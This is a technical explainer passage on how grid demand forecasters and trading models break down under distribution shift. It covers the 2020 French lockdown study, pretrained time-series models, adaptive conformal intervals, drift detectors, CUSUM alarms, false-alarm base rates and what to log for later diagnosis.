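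Real events rarely fit one row of the table. *Time Series Forecasting Benchmarks Need Scenario-Grounded Stress Testing* (Zhao, Xu and Xue, 2026) describes Winter Storm Uri, which hit Texas in February 2021, as a combination of record heating demand, frozen power stations and sensors that failed together. The paper criticises the usual robustness test, which adds independent random noise to clean data, because it cannot represent faults that share a cause.

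### When a model changes its own data

A market reacts to the people who trade in it, unlike the weather, which doesn't react to a demand forecast. *Performative Prediction* (2020) calls predictions "performative" when they influence the outcome they are meant to predict. It gives stock prices as an example, since price predictions determine trading and trading determines prices. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) writes D(θ) for the distribution of data that appears after somebody deploys a model with parameters θ, since changing the model changes the data.

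The usual response is to retrain on the new data, but successive models can keep switching between the same two choices. Suppose the broker's orders cost 0.10 percent at noon and 0.12 percent just before the market closes when the broker sends only a few at that time, and that sending all of them at either time adds 0.06 percentage points. A model trained on the old records sends everything at noon, which raises the cost to 0.16 percent. A few test orders at the close still cost 0.12 percent, so the retrained model moves everything to the close, where the cost rises to 0.18 percent. A few orders at noon now cost 0.10 percent again, so the next model moves everything back.

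If the broker places two thirds of the orders at noon and one third at the close, orders cost 0.14 percent at both times, and new data give the broker no reason to change the split. *Performative Prediction* considers this sort of equilibrium desirable, because the model is the best one for the data that result from its use. To find the equilibrium, the broker has to estimate how the market responds or move orders in small steps.

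Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, distinguish between learning, where a model is accurate because it has learned a pattern, and steering, where it is accurate because acting on its predictions pushes the outcome towards them. A trading model that predicts a rise and then buys heavily may cause the rise, and its record will then overstate how much it has learned about the market.

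Acting on a grid forecast can make it wrong. If operators see a forecast of record peak demand and ask customers to save electricity, the peak may never come. The forecast then looks too high in the records. Unless someone also records the request, a retrained model may predict less demand on the next very hot evening, and operators may not make the request they relied on last time.

### Competitors and attackers

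Competitors can remove a pattern by using it. Suppose a share tends to rise by 0.2 percent in the last half hour of trading because certain funds buy then, and that buying and selling it costs 0.08 percent. A firm whose model has found this pattern buys half an hour before the close. As other firms do the same, their purchases push the price up earlier, and the late rise shrinks to 0.05 percent, which no longer covers the cost. The model's inputs look the same as before, but the outcome is different, so this is a concept shift. Cohen and colleagues observe that financial markets are reactive and follow no universal laws, and mention that the growth of high-frequency trading changed the nature of many of them. (Firms that all follow the same signal can also destabilise prices, which is a separate problem.)

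Some people alter a model's inputs on purpose. A trader may place large buy orders and cancel them before they can be filled, so that other firms' models react to demand that doesn't exist. An intruder in a utility's network may change sensor readings slightly but keep each one within its normal range. CISA warns that attackers can manipulate an AI system's data, model or software to cause incorrect outcomes or bypass safety measures.

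Deliberate errors are more dangerous than random ones of the same size because random errors partly cancel. If 100 substation readings each have an independent random error of about 10 megawatts, the typical error in their total is about 100 megawatts. An attacker who shifts every reading by 10 megawatts in the same direction produces an error of 1,000 megawatts, and can choose the day when it does the most harm.

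Attackers can also tamper with training data, which is known as data poisoning. Cohen and colleagues consider complex learned models more exposed to this than traditional hand-built ones, whose users can easily monitor how they are fitted. Accidental errors in the data can have a similar effect. For example, if a database lists expired price quotes as live, a trading model may learn to pursue profits that were never available.

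### Forecasting demand in the 2020 lockdowns

The spring of 2020 was an unusually clear case of concept shift in electricity forecasting. When governments closed businesses and told people to stay at home, demand departed from its usual relationship to the date and temperature, even though temperatures themselves were normal.

Obst, de Vilmarest and Goude (2020), in *Adaptive Methods for Short-Term Electricity Load Forecasting During COVID-19 Lockdown in France*, studied how well a model performed that was of the type their employer, the utility EDF, uses as its main forecasting tool. They used half-hourly data on French electricity consumption from January 2012 to 7 June 2020 and the national average temperature. They trained the model on the records up to August 2019 and tested it on the rest.

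Forty-eight generalised additive models, one for each half hour of the day, estimate demand. Each adds up the separate effects of the type of day, the time of year, current and recent temperatures, and consumption one day and one week earlier, with some of these effects represented as smooth curves. The models' average error rose from 1.39 percent before the lockdown to 4.83 percent in its first month.

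The model failed badly even though it used the previous day's consumption, because it had also learned how demand differs between days of the week, for instance that it is much higher on Monday than on Sunday. During the lockdown, demand on every day came to resemble a Saturday's, so the learned differences were wrong.

Obst and colleagues tried two main ways of adapting the model. One keeps the learned curves but multiplies each effect by a coefficient, which a Kalman filter adjusts after every observation:

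new coefficient = old coefficient + gain × forecast error

The gain is large when the coefficients are uncertain and small when they are well established. In some versions the researchers also marked the start of the lockdown as a break, so that the filter treated its coefficients as highly uncertain from that date. The other approach, fine-tuning, starts from the old model and adjusts all of its parameters a little to fit the new data.

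| Average error, percent | Sept 2019 to 15 March 2020 | 16 March to 15 April | 16 April to 7 June |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 1.39 | 4.83 | 3.12 |
| Slow Kalman filter, no break | 1.38 | 4.81 | 2.85 |
| Fast Kalman filter, no break | 1.26 | 3.66 | 1.89 |
| Fast Kalman filter with break | – | 2.73 | 1.62 |
| Fine-tuning | – | 2.78 | 1.80 |
| Correction from Italian data alone | – | 4.11 | 6.09 |
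| Weighted combination of methods | 1.28 | 2.54 | 1.49 |

The slow filter hardly helped, because eight years of normal data outweighed a few weeks of lockdown. Marking the break made a large difference, but a person had to supply the date. This was easy because a president announced the lockdown on television, but it would be much harder for a gradual or unannounced change.

Italy had locked down a week before France, so the researchers also used the change in Italian demand to correct the French model. On the first two days, this reduced the root-mean-square error, which gives large errors more weight, from 3,005 to 1,984 megawatts. By the second period, the correction made the model much worse than no correction, because Italian consumption recovered faster than French consumption.

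The best result in the first month came from a combination that weighted each method by its recent performance. One method, which treated every day as a Saturday, had an error of 6.09 percent on its own. But its forecasts were too low where the others were too high, so adding it cut the combined error from 3.01 to 2.54 percent. A poor model can therefore improve a combination if its errors differ from those of the other models.

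Adaptation removed about two thirds of the extra error in the first month and nearly all of it afterwards. However, the tests used the temperatures that actually occurred instead of weather forecasts, which makes every error somewhat smaller than it would be in a control room. The figures are also averages over weeks, and the worst days came at the start, when the adaptive methods had the least data to learn from. The models mostly overestimated demand, which was the less dangerous error for a grid operator worried about shortages, but a sudden reopening could have made them underestimate it.

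### Pretrained models and data centres

Much recent work uses time-series models pretrained on large collections of data from many fields. A grid operator can use such a model as it is or fine-tune it on local records.

In *Empirical Assessment of Time-Series Foundation Models For Power System Forecasting Applications*, Za'ter and Hodge (2026) tested five time-series foundation models on Texas electricity demand from 2017 and 2018. Without local training, the models' average day-ahead errors were between 7.8 and 12.3 percent of peak demand, which they consider far too high for running a grid. Fine-tuning the models on a year of local data reduced the errors to about 3 percent, compared with 3.6 to 3.8 percent for two older types of neural network trained only on that year's data.

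After a shift, it matters more how well a model learns from a little new data. With a fifth of the year's data, the pretrained models had errors of 5.1 to 5.3 percent and the older networks 8.4 to 9.2 percent. In Za'ter and Hodge's demand results, the pretrained models needed roughly 60 percent of the data to match the older networks trained on all of it. This doesn't support their claim that a fifth is often enough for the pretrained models to do better. Needing less data is still useful for an operator who has only a few months of records from a changed grid.

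Newer models seem to need less local training. Kaljevic, Arzola and Zhang (2026), in *Benchmarking Time Series Foundation Models for Load Forecasting Under Covariate Uncertainty*, tested Chronos-2 on three North American datasets, including California from 2021 to 2025. Given only past data, the model had an error in California of 2.72 percent before fine-tuning and 2.55 percent after. These figures are not directly comparable with those from Texas, because they measure error as a share of actual demand and the models were given much longer histories. *Peak-Aware Short-Term Load Forecasting Across Distribution Grid Aggregation Levels* (2026) reports that Chronos-2 cut errors at times of high demand by around 30 percent compared with the best models outside the Chronos family.

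Chronos-2 can also take forecasts of the next day's temperature and of solar and wind output as inputs, unlike the other three pretrained models that Kaljevic and colleagues tested. When they supplied perfect values, the fine-tuned model's error in California fell from 2.55 to 2.13 percent. When they added random noise matching the errors of a simple statistical forecast, the error was 2.60 percent, slightly worse than with no forecasts. At five times that noise level, it was 3.75 percent. TimesNet, a model trained only on local data, performed better with the noisier inputs. In New England, its error at the highest noise level was 5.17 percent, compared with 7.29 percent for Chronos-2. Relying more on weather forecasts reduces a model's error when they are accurate but increases it when they are wrong, which matters because unusual weather can be hard to forecast.

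A good test score is harder to interpret for a pretrained model, because the test data may have been part of its vast training data. Zhao and colleagues think this risk has undermined the ordinary held-out test. Kaljevic and colleagues address the same concern about their own study. They note that the developers have disclosed the training data and that, as far as they can tell, it included none of the study's three datasets.

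Zhao and colleagues propose making controlled changes to the test data, such as adding a sensor fault of known size, so that the model cannot have encountered exactly that case. This works well for sensor faults because they don't change the true demand. To simulate a hypothetical lockdown, testers would also have to guess the demand, and the test would only be as good as that guess.

New data centres shift the data less dramatically than a lockdown does, but the shift lasts. Kaljevic and colleagues mention them among the developments that make power systems more complex, but don't measure their effect separately. Suppose a centre opens that draws a steady 500 megawatts. A model that relies mainly on temperature and the calendar will forecast 500 megawatts too little from then on, while one that uses yesterday's consumption will correct most of the error within a day or so. However, if the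 owner can move computing work between sites, the demand may appear and disappear for reasons that weather and calendar data don't show. The best remedy is probably a contract that requires the owner to tell the grid operator about such moves in advance.

### What each response costs

The simplest response to changing data is to train only on recent records, but Cohen and colleagues note that this often leaves much less data. Suppose the level of demand rises by 10 megawatts a day, random variation adds or subtracts about 600 megawatts on any day, and the operator estimates the current level by averaging the last n days. The average will be too low by about 5n megawatts, and its random error will be about 600/√n megawatts, so using more days increases the first error and reduces the second.

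| Days in the average | Error from old data | Random error | Combined error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 25 MW | 268 MW | 269 MW |
| 20 | 100 MW | 134 MW | 167 MW |
| 365 | 1,825 MW | 31 MW | 1,825 MW |

A window of about 20 days is best here, but a year would be far better if demand were stable. A real forecaster must also account for summer and public holidays, and a 20-day window in March contains no hot days. It usually makes sense to keep the long record for the seasonal patterns and use recent data only to adjust the level of demand, much as the Kalman filter did in France.

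Online updating, in which the model changes after every new outcome, avoids the need to choose a fixed window. But Cohen and colleagues warn that updating many parameters at once can make a learned model unstable. The French filter reduced this problem by adjusting only about a dozen coefficients for each half hour. With online updating, the model can also learn from a faulty sensor's readings, or an attacker can mislead it gradually. The updated model is also no longer the one that passed the tests, so the operator needs a rule for approving changes.

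Training for the worst case means choosing parameters that minimise the largest expected error over a set of plausible distributions, instead of the expected error under one. Somebody has to choose that set, and one that is too small may leave out the next crisis, while one that is too large makes the model too cautious to be useful. Cohen and colleagues describe this problem in option pricing, where the range of prices across all plausible models can be too wide for practical use. Similarly, a grid operator that always prepared for the worst conceivable evening would pay for idle power stations all year.

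A simpler model has fewer parameters to go wrong and is quicker to refit, but it may miss real patterns. The French additive model's error more than tripled despite its simplicity. Its simplicity made it easier to repair, because the researchers could find which effects had changed and correct them with a few weeks of data.

Physical constraints remain true whatever happens to the data. The power flowing into a substation has to equal the power flowing out plus losses, so a program can reject readings that break this rule. An attacker would have to alter several readings consistently to avoid detection. Markets have fewer such constraints, but Cohen and colleagues describe a useful kind for options, which excludes combinations of prices that would allow a riskless profit. Checking data against it can catch errors from many sources. These constraints only rule out impossible values, so a forecaster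 still has to estimate how much electricity people will use.

### Intervals that widen after a miss

None of these responses makes a forecast reliable in all conditions, so the control room also needs to know how much to trust each forecast. A forecast of "between 28.8 and 31.2 gigawatts" is more useful than "30 gigawatts" if the true value falls within such ranges as often as the forecaster claims.

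Conformal prediction builds such ranges around the forecasts of any model. The operator takes, say, 1,000 past days that it did not use for training and measures the model's error on each. If 900 of the errors are at most 1.2 gigawatts, the range is the forecast plus or minus 1.2 gigawatts. When old and new days are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information, a new error is equally likely to take any rank among the old ones. The range then contains the true value about 90 percent of the time, however poor the model is. After a distribution shift, the days are not exchangeable and this guarantee no longer holds.

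Gibbs and Candès replaced the fixed range with one that adjusts to its own mistakes. In their method, adaptive conformal inference, the user:

1. sets a target miss rate α, such as 0.1, and starts with a working rate α₁ equal to it;
2. builds each day's range so that it would have contained a share 1 − α_t of recent outcomes;
3. records err_t = 1 if the true value falls outside the range, and 0 if it falls inside;
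4. calculates the next working rate as α_{t+1} = α_t + γ(α − err_t).

The step size γ controls how quickly the range adapts, and Gibbs and Candès use 0.005. Each success raises the working rate by 0.0005, which narrows the range, and each miss lowers it by 0.0045, which widens the range. One miss cancels nine successes, so the working rate stays level only if the range misses one day in ten.

The long-run guarantee follows from this bookkeeping and needs no assumption about the data. If the working rate falls below zero, the range becomes infinitely wide and cannot miss. If it rises above one, the range is empty and must miss. The working rate therefore always stays between −γ and 1 + γ. Since it is just a running total of the differences between the target and the misses, those differences cannot build up, and over T days:

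|share of misses − α| ≤ (max(α₁, 1 − α₁) + γ) / (γT)

With α₁ = 0.1 and γ = 0.005, the right-hand side is 181/T. Guaranteeing a miss rate within one percentage point of the target therefore takes 18,100 days, or about 72 years of trading. A step size of 0.05 shortens this to less than eight years, but makes the width of the range fluctuate much more. The bound covers the worst case, and Gibbs and Candès show that the method does better when the distribution changes slowly.

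Gibbs and Candès tested their adaptive method on the volatility of 12 stocks, measured as the square of each day's return. They compared it with a method that used a fixed 10 percent rate. The predictions came from a standard statistical model, refitted every day on the previous 1,250 trading days. Gibbs and Candès chose the four stocks charted in the main text because the fixed method clearly failed on them, but they report that the adaptive method performed well on all 12. During the 2008 financial crisis, the fixed method's ranges for the mortgage company Fannie Mae missed far too often, while the adaptive method's miss rate stayed close to the target.

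The result also depended on how they measured error. They divided each error by the predicted volatility, so a large error counted for less when predicted volatility was high. When they used the plain error instead, coverage swung much further from 90 percent. Their only other experiment used US election results, and they acknowledge that two fields are not enough to show that the method works in general.

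### Misses that come together

A range that misses 10 percent of the time over several years can still miss every day for a month. With the settings above, it can take 23 misses in a row to bring the working rate from 0.1 to below zero, when the range is certain to contain the next value. After a calm period of 200 days without a miss, the working rate is 0.2, so the range is narrower when a crisis starts and can miss 45 days in a row.

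The stock experiment might not reveal such a run, because Gibbs and Candès averaged coverage over 500 days, and the target allows 50 misses in that time. They recognise in their theory that long spells in a more volatile state can make misses cluster. For the broker, 20 misses spread over two years are a nuisance, but 20 in a month could mean that its order limits are based on badly wrong estimates of risk when prices are moving most.

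*Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) describes the guarantee as weaker than the usual one because it covers only the average over the whole stream of data. It lists several later extensions, including a follow-up by the same two statisticians, *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022). The follow-up runs several copies of the method with different step sizes and gives more weight to those that have recently done well, to try to keep coverage near the target over shorter periods. This should shorten a run of misses, but the method still has to miss a few times before it can react. No useful range is guaranteed to contain the next day's outcome if that day can differ from the past in any way at all.

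The grid operator has an additional difficulty, because the errors it most wants to avoid are rare. Suppose it sets the target at one miss a year, or α = 1/365, with the same step size of 0.005. A single miss then makes the working rate negative, and the range stays infinitely wide for more than five months. A much smaller step avoids this, but the range then hardly adapts. Adaptive ranges are therefore useful for handling everyday uncertainty, such as when the operator decides how much flexible generation to have ready. The operator still needs reserves that do not depend on the forecast to cover the one large error a year.

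## Noticing failures that raise no error

Reserves can absorb one bad forecast, but an operator that doesn't notice the cause will get another the next day. Suppose a fault at the grid operator's weather supplier causes last Tuesday's temperatures to be sent every morning under a new date. The demand forecaster receives a complete file, finishes twenty minutes before its deadline, and predicts a peak of 30 gigawatts, but demand reaches 32.

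Conventional monitoring would show a healthy system, because it usually checks whether a program responds, how long it takes and how often it returns an error message. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) points out that these checks show whether a response arrived, not whether it was good. Of the public incidents the paper could verify, it classifies 53 percent as silent. The paper mainly covers systems built on large language models, so the figure doesn't carry over to forecasting models. It may also be too low, because silent failures that nobody notices don't become public incidents.

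Failures that raise no error can last a long time. Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring and Observability of Machine Learning Systems*, held focus groups with 37 people who work with machine learning in banking, financial technology, industrial technology and online retail. One participant recalled a data filter that excluded a quarter of the team's data, probably for a few months, before anyone noticed. The team relied partly on colleagues elsewhere in the company to report odd outputs.

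### How long it takes to be sure

The most direct way to find a silent failure is to compare the outputs with the ground truth, meaning the outcomes that show whether they were right. How quickly this works depends on when the outcomes arrive and how much they vary by chance. If a daily result has a standard deviation of σ, and its average worsens by Δ, the number of days needed to detect the change is about

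n = ((z_α + z_β) × σ / Δ)²

Here z_α = 1.645 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5 percent in a one-sided test for worsening, and z_β = 0.842 gives an 80 percent chance (the test's "power") of detecting a real change. With these values, n = 6.18 × (σ/Δ)².

Suppose the forecaster's average daily error rises from 2 to 3 percent, and daily errors have a standard deviation of 1.5 percentage points. Detecting the rise would then take n = 6.18 × (1.5/1)², or about 14 days.

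Failure in a trading strategy takes much longer to detect. Suppose a strategy's annual Sharpe ratio falls from an excellent 2 to a worthless 0. A year has about 252 trading days, so an annual ratio of 2 means that the average daily return is 2/√252, or 0.126, of its standard deviation. The firm therefore needs 6.18/0.126², or about 390 trading days (a year and a half), and the test would still miss one such collapse in five. Using hourly returns doesn't shorten the wait if they are independent, because the lower average return relative to the noise in each hour exactly offsets the benefit of having more observations.

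The same formula gives the other times in this table. The execution model's figures are based on assumed values of 200 orders a day and a standard deviation of 0.5 percent in the cost of an order.

| System | Change | Time to detect it |
|---|---|---|
| Forecaster | Average error rises from 2 to 3 percent | 14 days |
| Forecaster | From 2 to 2.5 percent | 56 days |
| Forecaster | From 2 to 2.2 percent | 348 days |
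| Trading strategy | Annual Sharpe ratio falls from 2 to 0 | 390 trading days |
| Trading strategy | From 2 to 1 | 1,560 trading days, or 6 years |
| Execution model | Average cost rises by 0.1 percentage points | 155 orders, or less than a day |
| Execution model | By 0.02 percentage points | 3,900 orders, or about 19 trading days |

The broker never learns the ground truth. It can measure the cost of every order within hours, which makes its position look better than the strategy's, but cost relative to the market's average price is only a substitute. All the times are also optimistic because they assume independent results. If each day's forecasting error has a correlation of 0.5 with the previous day's, as might happen when weather persists, the forecaster needs 42 days, three times as long.

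When the events a model predicts are rare, it may take years to detect a decline in its performance. Suppose a model that used to predict 90 percent of transformer failures now predicts only 70 percent. An exact version of the test needs about 25 failures to detect this drop, so an operator that loses three transformers a year would wait more than eight years. The forecaster's large errors present the same problem. If they rise from one a year to three, it takes about three years to be reasonably sure of the increase.

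Acting on a prediction can also remove the evidence of whether it was right. When a grid operator replaces a transformer because of an alarm, it never finds out whether the old one would have failed. Some teams in the study by Leest and colleagues handled this by making predictions for a small group of cases without acting on them. Others could not, because of regulation or the risk of losses. A grid operator can hardly leave a suspect transformer in service as an experiment, but it can take apart the ones it replaces and look for damage.

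### Input checks and drift statistics

Because outcomes are slow, operators also watch things they can measure at once, such as the inputs. A program can reject missing readings, impossible values and old timestamps before they reach the model. Myllyaho, Raatikainen and colleagues (2021) interviewed five experienced software architects for *On Misbehaviour and Fault Tolerance in Machine Learning Systems* and found that such checks were already in use. A check that compares each weather file with earlier ones would catch the supplier's fault on the second morning. However, somebody has to think of that check beforehand, and it wouldn't catch a thermometer that reads three degrees too low.

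Drift statistics compare many recent inputs with the training data. A popular one is the population stability index, or PSI, which comes from credit scoring. The user sorts the values of an input into groups and calculates

PSI = Σ (qᵢ − pᵢ) × ln(qᵢ / pᵢ)

where pᵢ is the share of training records in group i and qᵢ is the share of recent ones. *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (2023) gives the usual rule of thumb, under which a PSI below 0.1 means no substantial change and one above 0.25 means a substantial change.

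Suppose 40 percent of the forecaster's training days were below 10 °C, 50 percent were between 10 and 25 °C, and 10 percent were hotter. Over the past year the shares were 30, 50 and 20 percent. The PSI is 0.1 × ln(0.4/0.3) + 0 + 0.1 × ln(0.2/0.1) = 0.098. By the rule of thumb this is not a substantial change, even though the share of hot days, on which the model is weakest, has doubled.

With little data, the rule makes the opposite error and signals changes that haven't happened. If nothing has changed, PSI still averages roughly (k − 1)/n by chance for k groups and n recent records, provided the training set is large. With ten groups and 30 daily temperatures, that average is 0.3, so the operator would see a "substantial change" in most months. *A critical review* cites arguments that the threshold should depend on the sample size and the number of groups.

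In *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf*, Singh (2026) measured how often drift detectors raise false alarms. He simulated 30 days of monitoring on a standard set of census data, drawing every daily batch from the same distribution, so any alarm was false. The table gives the average number of days with an alarm.

| Detector | 50 records a day | 100 | 150 | 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PSI, threshold 0.2 | 30 | 29 | 12.2 | 1.6 |
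| Kolmogorov–Smirnov test | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Classifier that tries to tell old data from new | 3.0 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Maximum mean discrepancy | 0.4 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions, also detected real changes best. After Singh shifted people's ages, it raised an alarm on up to 90 percent of days, compared with 46 percent for the classifier and almost none for maximum mean discrepancy, a more general measure of distance.

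The PSI result fits the theory and contradicts *A Representation Learning Approach to Feature Drift Detection in Wireless Networks* (2025), which describes PSI as suitable for smaller samples. The other rows are less certain. A test with a 5 percent false-alarm rate should produce 1.5 false alarms in 30 days even with one input, so 0.2 looks too low. Singh also reports far fewer false alarms with a stricter threshold that corrects for testing many inputs at once, but his detailed tables show the same counts with and without the correction. The experiment used one dataset and five random repetitions.

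Without the correction, an operator who tests 40 inputs daily, each at the 5 percent level, should expect two false alarms a day. The operator also cannot rely on a single best statistic, because *Flexible and Efficient Drift Detection without Labels* (2025) found that different distance measures worked best for changes in the average, the spread and the relationships between inputs. It recommends combining several.

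None of these statistics can detect a concept shift. *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* (2026) used artificial data and weakened the link between an input and the outcome in twenty steps. The classifier's precision fell substantially, but three kinds of input monitor gave no reliable alarm.

In *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods*, Cerqueira, Gomes and colleagues (2026) show the same contrast in a larger test. They inserted artificial changes into seven real datasets and ranked 14 detectors. A detector that used only the inputs ranked first on every dataset when the input columns were suddenly shuffled, but its average rank was 13.1 out of 14 when the inputs stayed the same and the correct answers changed.

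### Unusual combinations and second opinions

An out-of-distribution score measures how unlike the training data a single new input is. It can catch combinations that simple range checks let through. Suppose temperatures in the north and south of the region usually rise and fall together, with a correlation of 0.9. On one day both are 1.5 standard deviations above average. On another the north is 1.5 above and the south 1.5 below. Every reading is ordinary taken separately. A common score, the squared Mahalanobis distance, takes the correlation into account:

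d² = (a² − 2rab + b²) / (1 − r²)

where a and b are the two readings in standard deviations and r is their correlation. The first day scores 2.4 and the second 45. If temperatures follow a normal distribution, only one day in a hundred scores above 9.2, so the second day deserves an alarm.

A novelty score reflects only the inputs that are measured. If those are temperature and the calendar, a mild Tuesday during a lockdown looks like any other mild Tuesday. The National Academies committee explains that neural networks that process images or other complex data also learn to represent only the features their training task required, so a detector that relies on them may fail to flag a new object that differs in some other way. The committee says developers can estimate a novelty detector's error rate by holding back some known novelties, but this assumes that future novelties will resemble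 them, which nobody can check before deployment.

The operator can also compare the forecaster with a simpler model, such as the fallback rule that takes last week's demand and corrects it for temperature. This comparison doesn't require actual demand, so a large disagreement can raise an alarm before the control room uses the forecast. But the simpler model is less accurate, and its errors hide small faults. If the forecaster's errors have a standard deviation of 2.5 percent, the rule's have one of 5 percent, and the errors are independent, the difference between the two forecasts has a standard deviation of 5.6 percent. A sudden bias of 3 percent in the forecaster would not be noticeable on the first day. Averaging the difference over 14 days reduces its standard deviation to 1.5 percent, so the bias begins to stand out.

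The fallback rule and the forecaster use the same weather supplier, so the old temperatures would mislead both. Buying the rule's weather forecast from a different supplier would probably improve this monitor more than any statistical refinement.

*Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (2025) presents a more formal version of the idea called D3M, a monitor that uses disagreement between models and is meant to ignore changes that don't reduce accuracy. The paper gives statistical guarantees under certain assumptions and tests the method on images and health data. It also reports that detection rates varied more between runs, so users have to tune the settings more strictly.

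### Adding up the errors

Once outcomes arrive, the operator should not simply repeat the 14-day test every morning, because its 5 percent false-alarm rate applies only to a single test on a date fixed in advance. A cumulative-sum test, or CUSUM, is meant for continuous use. For a forecaster whose average error should be 2 percent and must not rise to 3, it works like this:

new sum = the larger of 0 and (old sum + today's error − 2.5)

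The sum rises on bad days and falls towards zero on good ones. For example, daily errors of 2.1, 3.4, 1.8 and 4.0 percent give sums of 0, 0.9, 0.2 and 1.7. The operator raises an alarm when the sum passes a chosen level. A standard approximation can be used to estimate how often each level would cause false alarms and how long it would take to detect a real failure. These estimates assume that the errors are independent and normally distributed, with the same standard deviation of 1.5 points.

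| Alarm level | Average time between false alarms | Average time to notice a rise to 3 percent |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 72 days | 9 days |
| 7.5 | 250 days | 14 days |
| 10 | 800 days | 19 days |

The test detects larger failures sooner. If the old temperatures raise the daily error to 6 percent, the sum grows by 3.5 a day and passes 7.5 on the third day. The test is much worse at finding a problem confined to rare conditions, because a hundred mild days between two heatwaves will return the sum to zero. A separate sum for hot days avoids this but grows slowly because there are few such days. The operator should also keep the expected error fixed at 2 percent. If staff recalculate it every month from recent results, a slow decline in accuracy will raise the expected error too, and the test can miss the decline.

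*Yet Another Concept Drift Benchmark?* (2026) evaluates detectors by measures like those in the table, along with the share of changes they miss. It warns that studies define a detection differently. Some studies ignore every alarm after the first one following a change, while others count those later alarms as false, so false-alarm rates from two studies may not be comparable.

CUSUM is a reasonable default, but better detectors are available. In the benchmark by Cerqueira and colleagues, its average rank among 14 detectors, where 1 is best, ranged from 5.6 to 11.9 for sudden changes, depending on the type of change. A method called SEED ranged from 1.1 to 4.4. Most detectors did worse on gradual changes. The benchmark used classification tasks, shuffled the data to remove seasons and trends, and supplied every correct answer immediately. These conditions don't hold for a grid operator,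 so it should test candidate detectors on its own past errors before choosing one.

Some newer tests use imaginary bets against the claim that nothing has changed, and raise an alarm when the winnings become large. Their guarantee against false alarms holds no matter how often someone checks. In *What Changed?* (2026), one such test raised no false alarms but took 20 percent longer to detect changes. That seems a good trade-off for a control room, but the experiment used artificial data and only ten repetitions of each kind.

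### Estimating accuracy before the outcomes arrive

Some monitors try to estimate a model's current accuracy without outcome data. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (2025), a literature review, mentions techniques based on the model's own uncertainty, on a second model and on learning.

The first kind is the easiest to follow. Suppose the transformer model gives each alarm a probability that the transformer will fail. If these probabilities are calibrated, meaning that 40 percent of transformers given a 40 percent probability do fail, then 100 alarms with an average probability of 40 percent should include about 40 genuine ones. If the average falls to 15 percent next month, the operator can immediately expect only about 15 in every 100 new alarms to be genuine.

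Estimating accuracy from a model's own probabilities works when the mix of inputs changes but the probabilities remain correct. It is least reliable when the same inputs start leading to different outcomes, which is also when an estimate would be most useful. For example, if a new batch of insulating oil makes transformers fail twice as often at the same sensor readings, the model will output the same probabilities as before, and the estimate will not reveal the problem. The National Academies committee says that calibration needs comparatively little data, but that the data should match conditions after deployment as closely as possible.

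Evidence from real operations is thin for all these monitors. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 94 academic and industry sources, 78 of which presented a monitoring method or tool. Of those 78, 45 contained no formal evaluation, 24 reported offline or controlled tests, and only nine evaluated the monitor in live use. Only two of the 94 sources covered concept shift. Operators buying a monitoring product should ask for its false-alarm rate and detection time on data like their own, though the vendor may well never have measured them.

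### Why most alarms are false

Even an accurate monitor produces mostly false alarms if real faults are rare. Suppose 1 hour in 1,000 is faulty, and a monitor catches 99 percent of the faulty hours but also flags 2 percent of the good ones. In 100,000 hours:

- 100 hours are faulty, and the monitor flags 99 of them;
- 99,900 hours are good, and the monitor flags 1,998 of them.

The monitor raises 2,097 alarms, of which 99 are real, or about 1 in 21. Over a year the control room would get about 184 alarms, one every two days, and nine of them would be real. CISA asks infrastructure operators to know how a system's false positives compare with the base rate of true ones, and warns that false alarms distract staff and can lead to further mistakes.

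Catching more faults barely raises the share of alarms that are real. Even if a monitor caught all 100 faulty hours, only one in 21 of its alarms would be real. Cutting the false-alarm rate from 2 to 0.1 percent would make about half of them real.

One way to do this is to require two monitors to agree. If two monitors like this one erred independently, their joint alarm would flag 98 percent of the faulty hours but only 0.04 percent of the good ones, and 71 percent of the joint alarms would be real. A team in the focus groups of Leest and colleagues does something similar, treating a shift as important only when several signals move together, such as missing values in an input and a change in the predictions. The gain is smaller in practice because monitors do not err independently. A harmless heatwave can set off a drift statistic, an out-of-distribution score and a disagreement check on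 the same afternoon. Pairing an input monitor with one that tracks prediction errors gives more independent evidence, but the joint alarm then has to wait until outcomes are known.

The acceptable false-alarm rate depends on what an alarm triggers. If an alarm only prompts an analyst to look at a chart, it may be fine for only 1 alarm in 21 to be real. But if it stops the broker's model in the middle of an order, each false alarm costs money.

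### What to log

After an alarm, someone has to find out what the model did and why. This requires a record complete enough to reproduce the decision.

| Record | Demand forecaster | Order-execution model |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Arrival of each input; completion of the forecast | Decision, sending and confirmation, from synchronised clocks |
| Inputs | Temperatures and readings as received, with any gaps the program filled | Prices on offer, quantity still to buy, late or missing messages |
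| Versions | Model, code and settings | The same, plus the order limits in force |
| Output | Forecast and range for each hour | Size, price and timing, including decisions not to trade |
| Monitors | All scores and alarms | All scores, and any order that a pre-trade control stopped |
| What followed | Who accepted or changed the forecast; actual demand | Completed purchases and their prices |

The inputs are the easiest part of the log to get wrong. The log has to contain a copy of the values the model used, not just the location where they are stored, because weather services correct their records. If the supplier later corrects last Tuesday's temperatures, a rerun will produce a good forecast and the investigators will conclude that the model was fine. Copying the inputs takes little storage, even for the broker. A model that makes 20 decisions a second and records two kilobytes for each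 fills about 1.2 gigabytes in a trading day of eight and a half hours.

CISA recommends recording timestamps, inputs and outputs, and giving the AI system its own identity in the logs, separate from those of people and other machines. Otherwise an investigator may not be able to tell whether the model or an engineer changed a setting.

Stored records can still be hard to use. Participants in the study by Leest and colleagues said their systems stored version numbers but didn't automatically match them with alarms. One team spent two weeks tracing a rise in false positives to a configuration change where its source data came in. A chart that marks every change of model, code, settings or supplier on the same timeline as the monitors' scores could have shortened that search. It also helps to rerun a few randomly chosen decisions every month. If the outputs don't match the log, the log is incomplete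 and can be fixed before an incident.

### Explanation tools as a diagnostic aid

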